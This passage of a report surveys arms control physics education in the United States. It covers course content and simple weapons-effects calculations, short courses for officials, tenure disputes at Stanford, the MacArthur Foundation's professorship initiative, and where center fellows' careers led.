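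The University of Maryland, which was not one of the five original centers, has a much more mathematical course for physics and policy students. In *Science, Technology, and National Security*, Fetter (2024) assigned ten problem sets and a closed-book exam that allowed a calculator and one page of notes. Graduate students also wrote a policy memo with some quantitative analysis. Fetter warned students that the work on weapon effects might upset them.

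A course for policy students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology teaches what determines a missile's range and has students use a simple model of how an epidemic spreads. Problem sets count for 20 percent of the grade, the same as a classroom debate. The syllabus, *Science, Technology, and Global Security* (2026), includes part of a graphic history of the first atomic bomb and a chapter from the Princeton group's *Unmaking the Bomb*.

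Most of the calculations in this field are short. For example, the distance at which blast causes a given level of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive yield. A weapon with eight times the yield of another therefore causes the same level of damage at twice the distance, and so over four times the area. Eight of the smaller weapons have the same total yield as the larger one but could damage eight times the area that one of them could. Comparing two arsenals by total yield therefore understates the damage that the one with many small warheads could do.

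Radiation from fallout drops roughly tenfold each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. If people could safely spend one hour outdoors at a certain dose rate, they could spend about ten hours there once the rate had fallen tenfold. How far fallout travels is harder to calculate because it depends on the wind and the height of the cloud, as the French misjudgment over Tahiti in 1974 showed.

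Counting warheads leads to the main argument about strategic stability. A 1973 article by Lynn Davis and Warner Schilling, which is on both MIT OpenCourseWare's reading list and Fetter's, explains calculations of this kind. In the simplest version, if each attacking warhead has probability *p* of destroying a missile silo and the attacker aims *n* warheads at each one:

share of silos surviving = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

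Suppose a country has 100 silos, and its enemy aims two warheads at each. If *p*, the chance that a warhead destroys its silo, is 0.8, about four silos survive. The attack takes 200 missiles if each carries one warhead, but only 20 if each carries ten. Multiple warheads therefore make striking first look more attractive, which is why the students in Falcon's course were trying to limit them.

The answer depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is 0.6, 16 silos survive instead of four. Nobody has ever launched such an attack, so *p* has to be estimated from test flights and assumptions. The formula also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently of the others. The student then has to judge whether a leader would risk retaliation by even four missiles, plus any on submarines at sea. There is no formula for that judgment, and the Stanford textbook's warning about experts applies to it.

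Detecting a secret nuclear test involves a similar mixture of calculation and judgment. For an underground explosion in hard rock, a common formula is:

seismic magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A monitoring network that can reliably detect magnitude 4 seismic events should detect a test of about a quarter of a kiloton. Softer ground weakens the signal, so the smallest detectable yield varies from place to place. The student also has to decide whether a cheating government could learn anything useful from a smaller test. Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms control negotiator, taught a Stanford seminar on such questions. Gottemoeller (2021), in *Verification of 21st Century Arms Control Treaties*, argued that arms control monitoring still relied on methods from the 1970s, while environmental treaties had used widespread sensors much more.

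Fetter's course has no session on how governments negotiate treaties, which took up much of Stanford's 1971 outline. Students everywhere work with published numbers because the engineering details of weapons and the best data on their accuracy are secret. The 1971 outline included a lecture on this difficulty under the heading "access, clearance, and influence."

Much of the reading comes from the centers and their former members. Fetter assigned *Unmaking the Bomb*, the American Physical Society's missile defense study and a primer on satellites by David Wright, Laura Grego and Lisbeth Gronlund. Alexander Glaser, a co-director of Princeton's program, began teaching policy students a course on civilian and military uses of AI and robotics in fall 2026, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026).

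### Teaching policy to scientists

Stanford's science fellowship and Princeton's postdoctoral posts taught policy to a few scientists at a time. The Princeton School on Science and Global Security teaches more people, but for only a few days. It grew out of conversations between Frank von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev, who worried that few younger Russian scientists knew anything about arms control. Paul Doty and McGeorge Bundy had had the same worry about younger American scientists almost 20 years earlier.

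In September 1989 Princeton's researchers and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology held an eight-day school outside Moscow, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Princeton hosted the second school in 1990. The Moscow institute had its own center for arms control studies by 1991, and that center hosted the third. Small Chinese delegations attended all three, and the 1992 school took place in Shanghai. The Union of Concerned Scientists ran the later meetings until 2019, and Princeton took over in 2020.

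The participants are early-career scientists and engineers. They present research to one another and attend tutorials on how governments make nuclear policy and how scientists can take part. In October 2025, 16 people from eight countries discussed subjects such as nuclear forensics and warhead verification. Austrian ambassador Alexander Kmentt spoke about United Nations diplomacy on autonomous weapons. The 2024 meeting had 22 students from 12 countries.

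More than 500 people from over 40 countries have attended the school since 1989. Mian and Von Hippel write that, beyond technical competence, the school aims to build a community with "shared values and commitments." A few days are too short for the apprenticeship they consider central to Princeton's training, so the school probably works best as a way to find people who might want an apprenticeship.

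Physicists can also take shorter courses. The American Physical Society's *Short Course on Nuclear Weapon and Related Security Issues* (2017) ran for two days in Washington and covered nuclear strategy toward China and the alert status of weapons.

### Short courses for teachers and officials

Some programs trained people who would teach the material to others. In the 1980s MIT and Harvard ran a two-week summer program on the technical side of arms control for college teachers, whose fields ranged from the humanities to the natural sciences. Fifty attended in the fourth year, according to MIT's *Defense and Arms Control Studies Program Annual Report, Academic Year 1985-1986* (1986). The visiting lecturers included Bundy, Doty, Paul Nitze and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

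Courses for officials have often covered less technology. In 1985 Harvard's Kennedy School gave national security officials lectures on negotiation, regions of the world and economics. One colonel told The Harvard Crimson that the course was a good chance to "pick the brains" of people he did not usually see.

In October 2012 the United States Institute of Peace held a two-day course for congressional staff on nuclear weapons in China and Pakistan. Participants played executive branch officials in a different nuclear crisis each day. A congressional aide who had promoted the course told USIP (2012) that the organizers had hoped for six or seven people, but about 30 came.

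The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a Washington organization led by the former Pentagon official Henry Sokolski, offers a longer course for congressional and executive staff, military officers, diplomats and journalists. It began in 2013, and about 150 people had taken it by 2018. NPEC's *Call for Applications* (2025) lists 12 two-hour online seminars, plus guest lectures and a war game. Three of the seminars cover the basics of nuclear energy, including fission, reactors and making fuel. To earn a certificate, participants must attend eight of the 12 seminars, including four from a priority list of seven. Four of those seven cover other subjects, so someone could earn the certificate without attending any of the three on nuclear energy. NPEC scheduled another session to begin in September 2026.

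The Nuclear Threat Initiative has a newer program for senior congressional staff. It chose 17 people from both parties and both chambers for the first group, which discussed nuclear weapons policy, Iran's nuclear program, and AI's role in nuclear and biological threats.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of what participants in any of these courses remembered or used. NTI lists policymaking "informed by deeper understanding" among its results but gives no measurement. USIP reported attendance and one aide's praise, and NPEC publishes selected testimonials to attract applicants. A simple evaluation could test participants a year after the course and compare them with applicants who did not get a place.

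### How much physics is enough

Teachers have expressed their disagreement about this mostly through entry requirements. The current version of Fetter's course requires undergraduates to have taken two college physics courses, according to the University of Maryland's *Science and Global Security* (2026). Redwine and his MIT colleagues wanted a wide range of students. MIT OpenCourseWare, in a podcast episode, described the purpose of their course as teaching nonspecialists the science, technology and history of nuclear weapons together.

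Fetter wants students to be able to evaluate proposed weapons critically. In the dispute over the Patriot missile, an aide with that training could have worked out that the low frame rate of television video did not explain misses of several hundred meters.

Most congressional aides handle many subjects and can telephone an expert. Ryan Uyehara, an aide to a California congressman, wrote after NPEC's course that he now understood enough "to begin to know how to ask the right questions." Patrick Malone, a journalist, found that nuclear experts were more willing to talk to him once they saw that he knew the basics. Felicia Lopez, a government lawyer without a science background, had wondered whether the technical material would be useful in her job, but decided that it helped her understand the issues she dealt with. These testimonials were selected, but they are plausible accounts of how a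 little physics can help someone get better answers from experts.

Knowing whom to ask is not enough when the experts disagree, as they did over spent-fuel pools. Experts often disagreed about the inputs to a calculation, such as how hard the Soviets ran their reactors, so more physics would not always have settled these disputes.

An official who can redo a short calculation with different numbers can find the assumption that matters and ask each expert to defend it. This takes school algebra and some practice with problem sets, which the short courses for officials seem to lack. Maryland's physics requirement makes more sense for students who may become hybrid experts, since they will have to find mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

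## Why university careers in arms control physics were hard to build

Students who knew enough physics to catch an expert's mistakes still needed jobs that used this skill. The centers could offer them fellowships for a year or two, usually funded by short-term grants, but a permanent professorship normally had to come from a department. Physics departments hire and promote people for research in physics, and they seldom counted studies of missile defense or plutonium stocks as physics.

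### How departments choose professors

Under Stanford's current rules, departmental faculty and the university's academic leaders decide who gets tenure, using their "professional and scholarly judgment." *Chapter 2* of the university's faculty handbook, which covers appointments, defines tenure as security of appointment until retirement. An assistant professor normally has up to seven years to earn it. Stanford also has research professors outside the tenure system, but their jobs normally end when outside funding for their salaries ends. Some have a more secure "continuing term," which the university can still end if it decides to shrink the program.

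A physicist who spent two years at a center took a risk, because the work might appear in policy journals or congressional testimony while rival candidates spent the same two years publishing physics. According to the MacArthur Foundation's 2007 review of its science and security grants, a technical doctorate keeps its value far longer in policy work than in academic research. Returning to academic research became harder the longer a physicist stayed at a center.

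Frank von Hippel of Princeton told Physics Today that physics departments "do not see nuclear weapons policy analysis as physics" (*MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions*, 2003). He said molecular biology departments took the same view of work on biological weapons. Many physicists advised the government about weapons, but few taught the subject or did unclassified research on it at their universities. Clifford Singer, who directed the arms control program at the University of Illinois, said scientists doing interdisciplinary work had trouble getting tenure.

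Without professors, a center has few doctoral students. Judith Reppy of Cornell's Peace Studies Program told the magazine that the program had no doctoral candidates studying nuclear weapons. All three worked in programs that were about to receive grants to fix this problem, so they had a reason to stress it. But the foundation's reviewers came to a similar view four years later, after seeing how hard it was for new interdisciplinary programs to establish themselves in areas that older disciplines already covered.

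### The Stanford dispute of 1988

In the last week of November 1988, Sidney Drell resigned as co-director of Stanford's center. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), he had complained that the center could not appoint its own professors because it was not a real university department. He had been seeking regular faculty posts for Coit Blacker, Sally Ride and Theodore Postol.

Ride and Postol were hard for a physics department to judge. Postol had come from government weapons analysis, and in MIT Technology Review's *Postol vs. the Pentagon* (2002), Drell called him "a unique resource" for accurate technical analysis of military systems. Ride had studied physics at Stanford but then was an astronaut from 1978 to 1987. At the center she worked on ways to verify nuclear warheads, according to Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*. Neither had spent the decade on the kind of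 research that wins tenure in physics.

The newspaper reported that Ride might be the next to quit, which would pressure Stanford to change its policy. Ride had refused all interviews since joining the center, but she let Postol speak for her. He said she was using her contacts to look for positions elsewhere, and that he was thinking of leaving too. *Stanford's Donald Kennedy*, Barinaga's profile of the university's president, called the episode a "mutiny" by the center's scientists over control of academic appointments.

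The Los Angeles Times item gave only the scientists' side. Stanford probably had the usual concerns that a center with the right to appoint professors would commit the university for decades to people no department had evaluated, and that every other research center could then ask for the same right.

Stanford had bypassed a department before, when its president recruited John Lewis by telephone. At the center's 2009 anniversary party, Lewis recalled that the new chairman of political science greeted him with "Who in the hell are you?", according to CISAC's published transcript. He told the audience that he recommended the modern process of reference letters and a full review.

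### What became of the four

Drell lost the least because he already had a professorship at Stanford's accelerator laboratory. He remained its deputy director until 1998, according to *Sidney D. Drell*, and later started a program at Stanford's Hoover Institution on practical steps toward a world without nuclear weapons. MIT Technology Review dates his resignation from the center to 1989, so he may have announced it in November and left some months later.

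Postol moved to MIT in 1989. MIT's *Theodore Postol* lists his chair in the Program in Science, Technology, and Society, which is not a physics department.

Ride became a professor of physics at the University of California, San Diego, in July 1989, but half of the job was directing the California Space Institute. The Los Angeles Times' *Astronaut Ride to Pursue Dual Interests at UCSD* reported that she wanted to combine teaching with the space program. She returned to space research and left behind the work on warhead verification she had done at Stanford.

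Blacker, who was not a physicist, had already found a post at the University of Southern California, where he became an associate professor of international relations in 1988, according to Stanford News Service's *Blacker named to National Security Council post*. He returned in 1991 as the center's director of studies, later became a senior fellow of its parent institute, and directed that institute from 2003 to 2012.

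His return was easier because Stanford had changed its rules. In 1990 the university's faculty senate approved two new ranks, senior fellow and center fellow, for designated policy centers and institutes. Senior fellows count as members of the professoriate. The timing suggests the dispute helped prompt the change, but the senate was redefining all the professorial ranks in 1989 and 1990 and may have had other reasons.

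Even now, only five of Stanford's research units, all policy institutes, can make faculty appointments, according to Stanford University's *Faculty and Academic Affairs*. One is the Freeman Spogli Institute, the center's parent, and another is the university's institute for artificial intelligence. The center can now get a professor without a department's agreement, but it still needs its parent institute's.

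### The departments' case

Stanford's professors argued over the same question again in February 2020, when the faculty senate was deciding whether center fellows could lead research grants and act as principal advisers on doctoral dissertations. Espinosa (2020), in *Faculty Senate gives Academic Council membership to center fellows*, reported the political scientist Judith Goldstein's argument that people hired for a policy institute might not have the right interests or training to supervise a dissertation. Goldstein also objected that someone excellent at "some kind of physics" could end up on university committees, making decisions far outside that field.

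Jeremy Weinstein, a member of both the political science department and the Freeman Spogli Institute, replied that departments would still approve the advisers for their own students. This dealt with dissertations but not with Goldstein's complaint about committees. He added that an institute could hardly recruit excellent people if it didn't let them run grants or work with students. The senate sided with him, 30 years after it had created the rank.

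Departmental control has another advantage neither of them mentioned. The members of an arms control center tend to share a view of arms control, and if they chose their own professors they might favor people who agreed with them. A physics department has less reason to care what a candidate thinks about missile defense.

A tenured appointment can also outlast the problem it was meant for, and a university hiring someone for 30 years has to consider that risk. Lynn Eden recalled that when the Soviet Union collapsed, some of the Stanford center's fellows had their dissertations "ripped out right from under them," though she said they all recovered. In about 1991 a dean mistakenly told Scott Sagan, later the center's co-director, that the problems of security were "pretty much over" and advised him to change fields.

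Departments defend tenure as a protection for independent work, and Postol's career supports that argument. After he criticized the Patriot missile, the Defense Department investigated whether he had broken security rules. Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer and a generous donor to MIT, attacked his analysis. Postol came to believe that MIT cared more about the company than about defending him, and he said so publicly. He kept his chair, but if he had depended on grants, MIT could have let him go by not renewing them.

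Tenured professors are hard to remove, even if they turn out to be careless, which is a good reason to keep tenure hard to get. That same security is an equally good reason to give tenure to some arms control physicists, who need protection more than most professors do because their work is to check the claims of governments and weapons manufacturers.

### MacArthur's attempt to create professorships

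Von Hippel said that by 2003 he knew of no new faculty appointment in the field in the country since the end of the Cold War. The fall in the stock market had also left many foundations with less money, and in the autumn of 2001 two of them, the W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Merck Company Foundation, stopped funding international security. The MacArthur Foundation asked experts and other funders what to do, and many recommended strengthening university centers.

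The MacArthur Foundation committed more than $50 million over six years to the Science, Technology and Security Initiative, which was meant to create 10 tenured professorships and 100 positions for mid-career scientists and postdoctoral researchers. Before the official launch, Physics Today reported only five tenured posts.

Some of the ambition came from the universities. The foundation had asked for proposals to help young and mid-career scientists, and Kennette Benedict, who ran its security program, said the universities "responded in ways we hadn't anticipated." The head of Georgia Tech's school of international affairs said his school had suggested a tenured post.

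The universities had to authorize the new posts and agree to keep paying for them even if the foundation gave nothing after the first three years. A professor hired at 40 might stay for 25 or 30 years, so three years of grant money would cover about a tenth of the cost, and the rest depended on the university keeping its commitment.

The foundation announced these first grants to American universities:

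| University | First grant | Announced use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $2.1 million | Expanding a technical working group on missile defense, arms reductions and space |
| Princeton | $1.95 million | Two new tenured posts in the policy school |
| Stanford | $1.35 million | Research on nuclear smuggling and the protection of fissile material |
| Illinois | $1.35 million | Adding biological, chemical and cyber weapons to its arms control program |
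| Georgia Tech | $1.248 million | A new faculty post in international affairs |
| Maryland | $1.2 million | New approaches to arms control based on disclosure |
| Carnegie Mellon | $1.158 million | Research on vulnerability to terrorism |
| Cornell | $1.109 million | A new faculty post, plus postdoctoral and graduate research |
| Harvard | $946,000 | Continuing six fellowships at Managing the Atom |

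Of the five original centers, only Cornell's and Princeton's planned to add professors. Harvard, Stanford and MIT, which had the best-known programs, put their grants into fellowships and research. Physics Today reported that Illinois and Carnegie Mellon would use their grants for tenured posts.

Most of the planned posts were outside science departments. Princeton wanted physical and biological scientists for its policy school. Georgia Tech (2003) promised an associate professor that its school of international affairs would share with a college of computing, science or engineering. A shared post gives technical colleagues a say in the hiring, but the person hired then has to satisfy two groups of colleagues.

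A later round of nearly $8 million went to Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and Georgia Tech, all of which had offered tenured posts in the first round. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Georgia Tech's share would pay for two new tenured professors. Cornell's would support its new tenured post and possibly a second permanent position in research.

### The 2007 review

When the foundation reviewed the initiative in its fourth year, the initiative had directly supported about three dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The reviewers estimated that by the end of the grants it would reach 60 to 70 percent of its goal of adding 100 new professionals to the field, most of them working on nuclear weapons and space.

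These numbers are a poor measure of permanent jobs. The 100 positions announced at the launch included research stays as short as three months, so filling all of them would not have created 100 careers. The reviewers wrote that the initiative might have overestimated how many professorships it could create. Many of the graduate students it supported doubted that they had a future in university research because they saw few permanent posts, and the reviewers agreed that there were few.

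The reviewers doubted that science and engineering departments would hire young scholars in this field, and thought that even those who got tenure might find the departments unwelcoming. Public policy schools looked more promising, but the universities that had them had proposed few new posts.

Policy schools already hire from several disciplines and expect some of their professors to advise governments, so a physicist who writes about plutonium fits in more easily there than in a physics department. But physics students usually earn their doctorates under professors in physics departments. A policy school can therefore give such a physicist a permanent job, but it is not well placed to train more of them. Princeton's program partly got around this by training people who had already finished their doctorates.

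### Cornell's new post and its old promise

Many recipients used their MacArthur money for positions they already had. Harvard's grant allowed this, since the foundation had announced that it would continue existing fellowships, but it added nobody to the permanent faculty. Cornell, with its provost's support, created a new post shared by the Peace Studies Program and the Department of Science and Technology Studies, which studies how science works and how it affects society. Like Postol's chair at MIT, the post was outside physics.

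Cornell had been less reliable with an earlier grant. In 1978 the Ford Foundation offered the Peace Studies Program $500,000 for an endowment if the university added $250,000. Ford worried that universities might lose interest in the subject, so it also required Cornell to give the program $30,000 in the first full year, on top of the endowment income, and to increase that amount as the university's budget grew.

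Cornell never paid this supplement. It gave the program some office space and administrative help, which shrank over time. If the endowment paid out 5 percent a year, a typical rate, it would have produced $37,500 at the start. The promised $30,000 supplement would have raised that to $67,500, so Cornell's failure to pay it cost the program about 44 percent of its planned income. Adjusted for inflation, the $30,000 would be worth nearly $150,000 in 2025, and Cornell's budget grew faster than inflation.

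The university's leaders knew about the problem early. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, had also told Ford that the university would look for more endowment money to protect the program's income from inflation. In 1983, after Reppy found the commitment, Robert Barker, a vice president, wrote in a memo that Cornell had not looked for the money and might be "delinquent." Members of the program were still pressing the administration in 2016, without success.

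Ford could have asked for its endowment back, but it had turned to other causes and its staff had changed. MacArthur's initiative had the same weakness, because it relied on universities to keep paying for professors long after the foundation had stopped checking.

### The posts in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a count of the surviving MacArthur posts. A tenured professor is hard to remove, so a university can keep its promise for decades by leaving the first holder in place. The post is more at risk when that person retires or moves, because the department or school can then use the vacancy for another subject. Someone hired at 40 in 2004 would be 62 in 2026, so some of these decisions are probably still to come. A useful count would list each post, its first holder, and the successor's field.

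## Where the people trained at the centers ended up

Many scientists who trained at the centers left universities because few professorships were open to them. The MacArthur Foundation had meant its initiative to produce university researchers, but its 2007 review found that the initiative had also helped people move out of science and into security work outside academia. One reason was the longer-lasting value of a technical doctorate in policy work. The reviewers described a "very competent cadre" of center graduates in advocacy groups, think tanks and other nonacademic jobs. Advocacy groups also served as "way stations" for young scientists who were still deciding whether to change careers.

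None of the centers appears to have published a full count of where its people went. Harvard's Belfer Center had more than 1,700 former fellows and staff, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. According to the center's *Our Impact*, more than 1,000 fellows, students, faculty and staff have moved on to "influential positions," a term it doesn't define. Stanford's center had 399 former fellows by 2017. The Scoville Fellowship, which places young people with peace and security groups in Washington, reports that it has awarded 222 fellowships and that 129 of its fellows have earned graduate degrees.

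### Twenty-three careers

The people in this table were students, fellows or junior staff when they came to a center. They are listed roughly by their main later work, in this order: government, independent groups, weapons laboratories, American universities, universities abroad, and jobs outside the field. A dash means the centers' accounts do not give the person's discipline.

| Person | Center | Discipline or earlier work | Role there | Later posts |
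|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Timbie | Stanford | Physics | Student in the early course | US arms control negotiator |
| Gloria Duffy | Stanford | Arms Control Association | Fellow, from 1980 | First director of the Ploughshares Fund; deputy assistant secretary of defense |
| Condoleezza Rice | Stanford | Political science | Fellow, then associate director | National security adviser; secretary of state |
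| Bonnie Jenkins | Harvard | — | Predoctoral fellow, 2002–05 | Under secretary of state for arms control |
| Michèle Flournoy | Harvard | — | Research fellow, 1989–93 | Under secretary of defense for policy |
| Laura Holgate | Harvard | — | Project coordinator, from 1990 | Pentagon and White House posts; ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Dan Fenstermacher | Princeton | Physics | Junior researcher | State Department lead on converting foreign research reactors |
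| Joshua Handler | Princeton | Greenpeace | Doctoral student | State Department analyst |
| Jungmin Kang | Princeton | Nuclear engineering | Postdoctoral fellow, late 1990s | Chair of South Korea's nuclear regulator |
| Edwin Lyman | Princeton | Physics | Postdoctoral fellow, mid-1990s | Nuclear Control Institute; Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Gordon Thompson | Princeton | — | Postdoctoral fellow, 1979–80 | Founded the Institute for Resource and Security Studies |
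| David Albright | Princeton | Physics | Postdoctoral fellow | Founded the Institute for Science and International Security |
| Eva Uribe | Stanford | Chemistry | Postdoctoral fellow, to 2017 | Analyst at Sandia, a weapons laboratory |
| Scott Kemp | Princeton | — | Doctoral student | Professor of nuclear engineering, MIT |
| Alexander Glaser | Princeton | Physics | Postdoctoral fellow | Professor and program co-director, Princeton |
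| Zia Mian | Princeton | Physics | Researcher, from 1997 | Program co-director, Princeton |
| Zhang Hui | Princeton | Chinese weapons-design institute | Postdoctoral fellow, 1997–99 | Researcher at Harvard's center |
| Vipin Narang | Harvard | Political science | Research fellow | Professor, MIT; acting assistant secretary of defense |
| M. V. Ramana | Princeton | Physics | Researcher, from 1998 | Professor, University of British Columbia |
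| Shen Dingli | Princeton | Physics | Postdoctoral fellow, 1989–91 | Professor, Fudan University, Shanghai |
| Li Bin | Princeton | Chinese weapons-design institute | Postdoctoral fellow, 1995–96 | Professor, Tsinghua University, Beijing |
| Jessica McLaughlin | Stanford | Engineering | Undergraduate thesis student | Management consultant |
| Fareed Zakaria | Harvard | — | Research fellow, 1988–91 | Television host and columnist |

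Of the 13 people from Princeton, seven went to universities, three to independent groups and three to governments. Six of the ten from Harvard and Stanford made their main careers in government, and none in an advocacy group. These numbers cover only the people whom the centers and their founders chose to mention, so they don't show the rates for everyone who trained there.

The table omits Allison Macfarlane, the former Nuclear Regulatory Commission chair, because Von Hippel and Kurokawa mention her only as a co-author of the spent-fuel paper, not as a former Princeton fellow.

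Glaser's appointment shows how hard it was to become a professor. Frank von Hippel's post had been entirely in Princeton's policy school, and he doubts that the physics department would have accepted him. By the time Glaser applied to succeed him, the school made only joint appointments with other departments. The engineers who shared Glaser's appointment insisted that he make important original contributions to engineering, beyond using physics intelligently in policy work. He did, and he got tenure. Von Hippel still thinks Glaser's contributions to arms control should have been enough.

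Some of Princeton's former fellows trained successors in other countries. Li Bin had expected to run the arms control program at the weapons-design institute that sent him, but its new managers were less interested and he resigned. The Ploughshares Fund supported him for a couple of years until Tsinghua hired him. One of his students later met von Hippel in Beijing and exclaimed, "You're my grandfather!" Zhang and von Hippel published satellite images of former Chinese military plants in an article on verifying a production cutoff. The Chinese government was displeased, and Zhang stayed away from the country for a few years.

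### Those who arrived already eminent

William Perry, Michael May and Siegfried Hecker were already experts when they came to Stanford's center, which gave them offices, students and colleagues. Perry had been a senior Pentagon official, May had directed the Livermore laboratory, and Hecker came from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker later became the center's co-director.

Princeton's senior visitors are harder to classify. José Goldemberg was already president of Brazil's main scientific association when he first visited in 1978, so the program deserves little credit for his becoming a minister. Alan Krass, an established academic, used his visit to move into a State Department career. His short stay may have mattered more to him than a full fellowship did to some younger people.

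The Belfer Center's *Alumni* page presents 17 people as "the Belfer Pipeline." Five were fellows, and eight helped run the center or one of its projects. The other four profiles list no junior post there. Susan Rice, for example, became a senior fellow in 2017, after serving as President Obama's national security adviser. Sixteen of the 17 have held government posts, but the 17 are only about 1 percent of the center's former fellows and staff. None of the profiles includes scientific training, so they don't show how many hybrid experts Harvard produced.

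### A Stanford cohort

The best check on such lists comes from Stanford's CISAC, which published the next posts of 17 departing or continuing fellows in June 2019 (CISAC 2019). The center had hosted 21 fellows two years earlier, so the list probably covers most of the 2019 group.

| Next post | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Assistant professorship | 5 |
| Postdoctoral or other research post | 9 |
| Company | 2 |
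| Military | 1 |
| Civilian government, advocacy group or weapons laboratory | 0 |

One of the five assistant professors was going to spend time as a postdoctoral fellow first. Two of the nine researchers were staying at Stanford for another year, and two were moving to Harvard's center. Five of the 17 were going to posts in Europe or Singapore.

Sixteen of the 17 people on Harvard's page had worked in government, but only one of the 17 on Stanford's list was about to, an officer with a new military assignment. Some of this gap is due to timing, because the Stanford list gives only people's next jobs. Narang was a fellow and then a professor at MIT before he went to the Pentagon, and some of the Stanford fellows may also move into government later. But Harvard chose its 17 because they had done well, so its page can't show what usually happens to a fellow.

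Two years earlier, eight of Stanford's 21 fellows had described their plans in CISAC (2017). Seven were going to universities or research institutes. The eighth was Uribe, the chemist who joined Sandia. She wrote that talking to people who had held high office in Washington made her realize she would rather continue with technical research. That was useful to learn, but she would count as a failure if the fellowship were judged by how many fellows became officials.

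Another of the eight, Cameron Tracy, studied the burial of plutonium from weapons. Tracy's curriculum vitae (2026) lists two postdoctoral posts at Stanford, one at Harvard's center and a fellowship at the Union of Concerned Scientists, followed by a return to Stanford's center as a research scholar and a move to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025. Tracy held these six posts in about ten years, none with the title of professor, and stayed in the field by moving among the centers and the advocacy group closest to them.

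### Why some centers produced officials and others critics

Harvard and Stanford are better known for training officials and Princeton for training outside critics, although Fenstermacher and Handler both went from Princeton to the State Department. The difference is partly due to the size of the centers. Harvard had more than 400 research fellows in its first 25 years, while Princeton, at one or two postdoctoral fellows every two years, would have trained roughly 12 to 25 in the same length of time. Harvard would have produced far more officials even if each fellow had the same chance of reaching high office.

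The centers also attracted different people, if von Hippel's impression of Princeton's activist recruits is right. Handler had spent eight years at Greenpeace. Lyman, who was finishing a doctorate in string theory at Cornell, offered to work for free, but after about two months von Hippel decided he had to pay him.

The centers also trained people differently. By von Hippel's account, Harvard and Stanford each take about ten postdoctoral fellows a year, who arrive with a well-developed project, usually stay a year and meet senior researchers mainly at seminars. Princeton's fellows become known through the papers they write with the staff during their apprenticeship. Someone known for publishing criticism of a government program is a natural recruit for the Union of Concerned Scientists, but perhaps less so for the agency that runs the program. Albright, who worked with von Hippel, came to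 disagree with him and became a persistent critic of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for reasons von Hippel says he has not been able to understand.

Harvard's fellows, by contrast, worked near people who would later have government jobs to fill. When Ashton Carter went to the Pentagon to carry out the Nunn-Lugar program, Holgate, Graham Allison and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall also went to Washington to work on it. Stanford had a similar connection through Perry, under whom Duffy served. According to CISAC, Perry said at the center's 2009 anniversary party that people build up intellectual capital at a place like Stanford and spend it in government. Paul Stockton moved the other way, coming to the center after about four years of working for a senator. When Lynn Eden asked him why he had left Washington, he said, "I couldn't take the lying anymore." He was about to return there when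 she told the story.

MIT doesn't fit clearly into either group. The MIT Security Studies Program's *Catching Up with Security Studies Program Graduates* contains interviews with three new PhDs. One had gone to RAND, which does much of its research for the government, one to a university, and one to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants a more restrained foreign policy. MIT's physicists had closer ties to outside critics. Laura Grego held a fellowship in MIT's nuclear engineering department while on leave from the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to the Stanton Foundation (2021), which funded the fellowship.

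### Whether the training made the difference

Fellowships go to people a committee already thinks are promising. Some of them would have reached high office anyway, so a list of successful alumni overstates a center's effect. Jessica Tuchman Mathews entered the field without training at one of the centers. Within four years of finishing a doctorate in biophysics, she was working on nuclear proliferation at President Carter's National Security Council, according to the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. She credits a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which chose her for its first class in 1973.

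A fair test would compare fellows with similarly qualified people who did not get a place, most obviously the rejected finalists. If 40 percent of a center's fellows and 30 percent of its rejected finalists later worked in government, the fellowship would have raised the share of fellows entering government by at most about ten percentage points, and by less if the committee had picked the stronger candidates.

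Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, compared fellows with finalists for four American fellowships that place people in government jobs. They used online professional profiles to trace the careers of 2,141 people from ten years before each applied to up to nine years after. They compared the change in government employment in each group, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. In the year after the program, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap narrowed but remained eight years after the program began.

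That is a large effect, but 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. Without the comparison, the programs could have taken credit for many careers that would have happened anyway. The centers' effect on government employment is probably smaller than 30 points, because a year at Harvard or Stanford does not place anyone in an agency. They could have a larger effect on whether physicists stay in arms control, since physicists have few other ways to learn the subject full time.

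Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for the science-and-security centers, although researchers in nearby fields have had the necessary records. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, used the files of people who applied for federal biomedical fellowships between 1996 and 2008 to estimate the fellowships' effect on their research careers. The National Research Council's *Assessing the United States Institute of Peace Jennings Randolph Senior Fellowship* (2008) studied a program closer to the centers' subject. Its committee compared the employment and research topics of the applicants with those of the roughly 250 fellows, but it surveyed only the former fellows about what they did afterward.

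Harvard and Stanford could run the test if they have kept their application files. Ten fellows a year for 20 years is 200 fellows. If they were compared with 200 finalists, and about 30 percent of each group worked in government, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one Linos and her co-authors found, but not a small one. Princeton could compare perhaps 20 fellows with 20 finalists, which would give a margin of about 28 points. For a program that small, individual histories are better evidence, such as whether a fellow had left physics before arriving and who offered them their next job.

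## Advocacy, funding and the claim to neutral expertise

People from the centers needed others to trust their calculations, whether they joined the government or criticized it, but they disagreed about how to earn that trust. Some tried to be advisers whom both parties would believe. Others worked openly for disarmament and published analysis that their opponents could check. The historian Benjamin Wilson has argued that the most admired experts of the Cold War were not independent, because they had ties to the institutions that developed the weapons.

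### The adviser whom both parties trust

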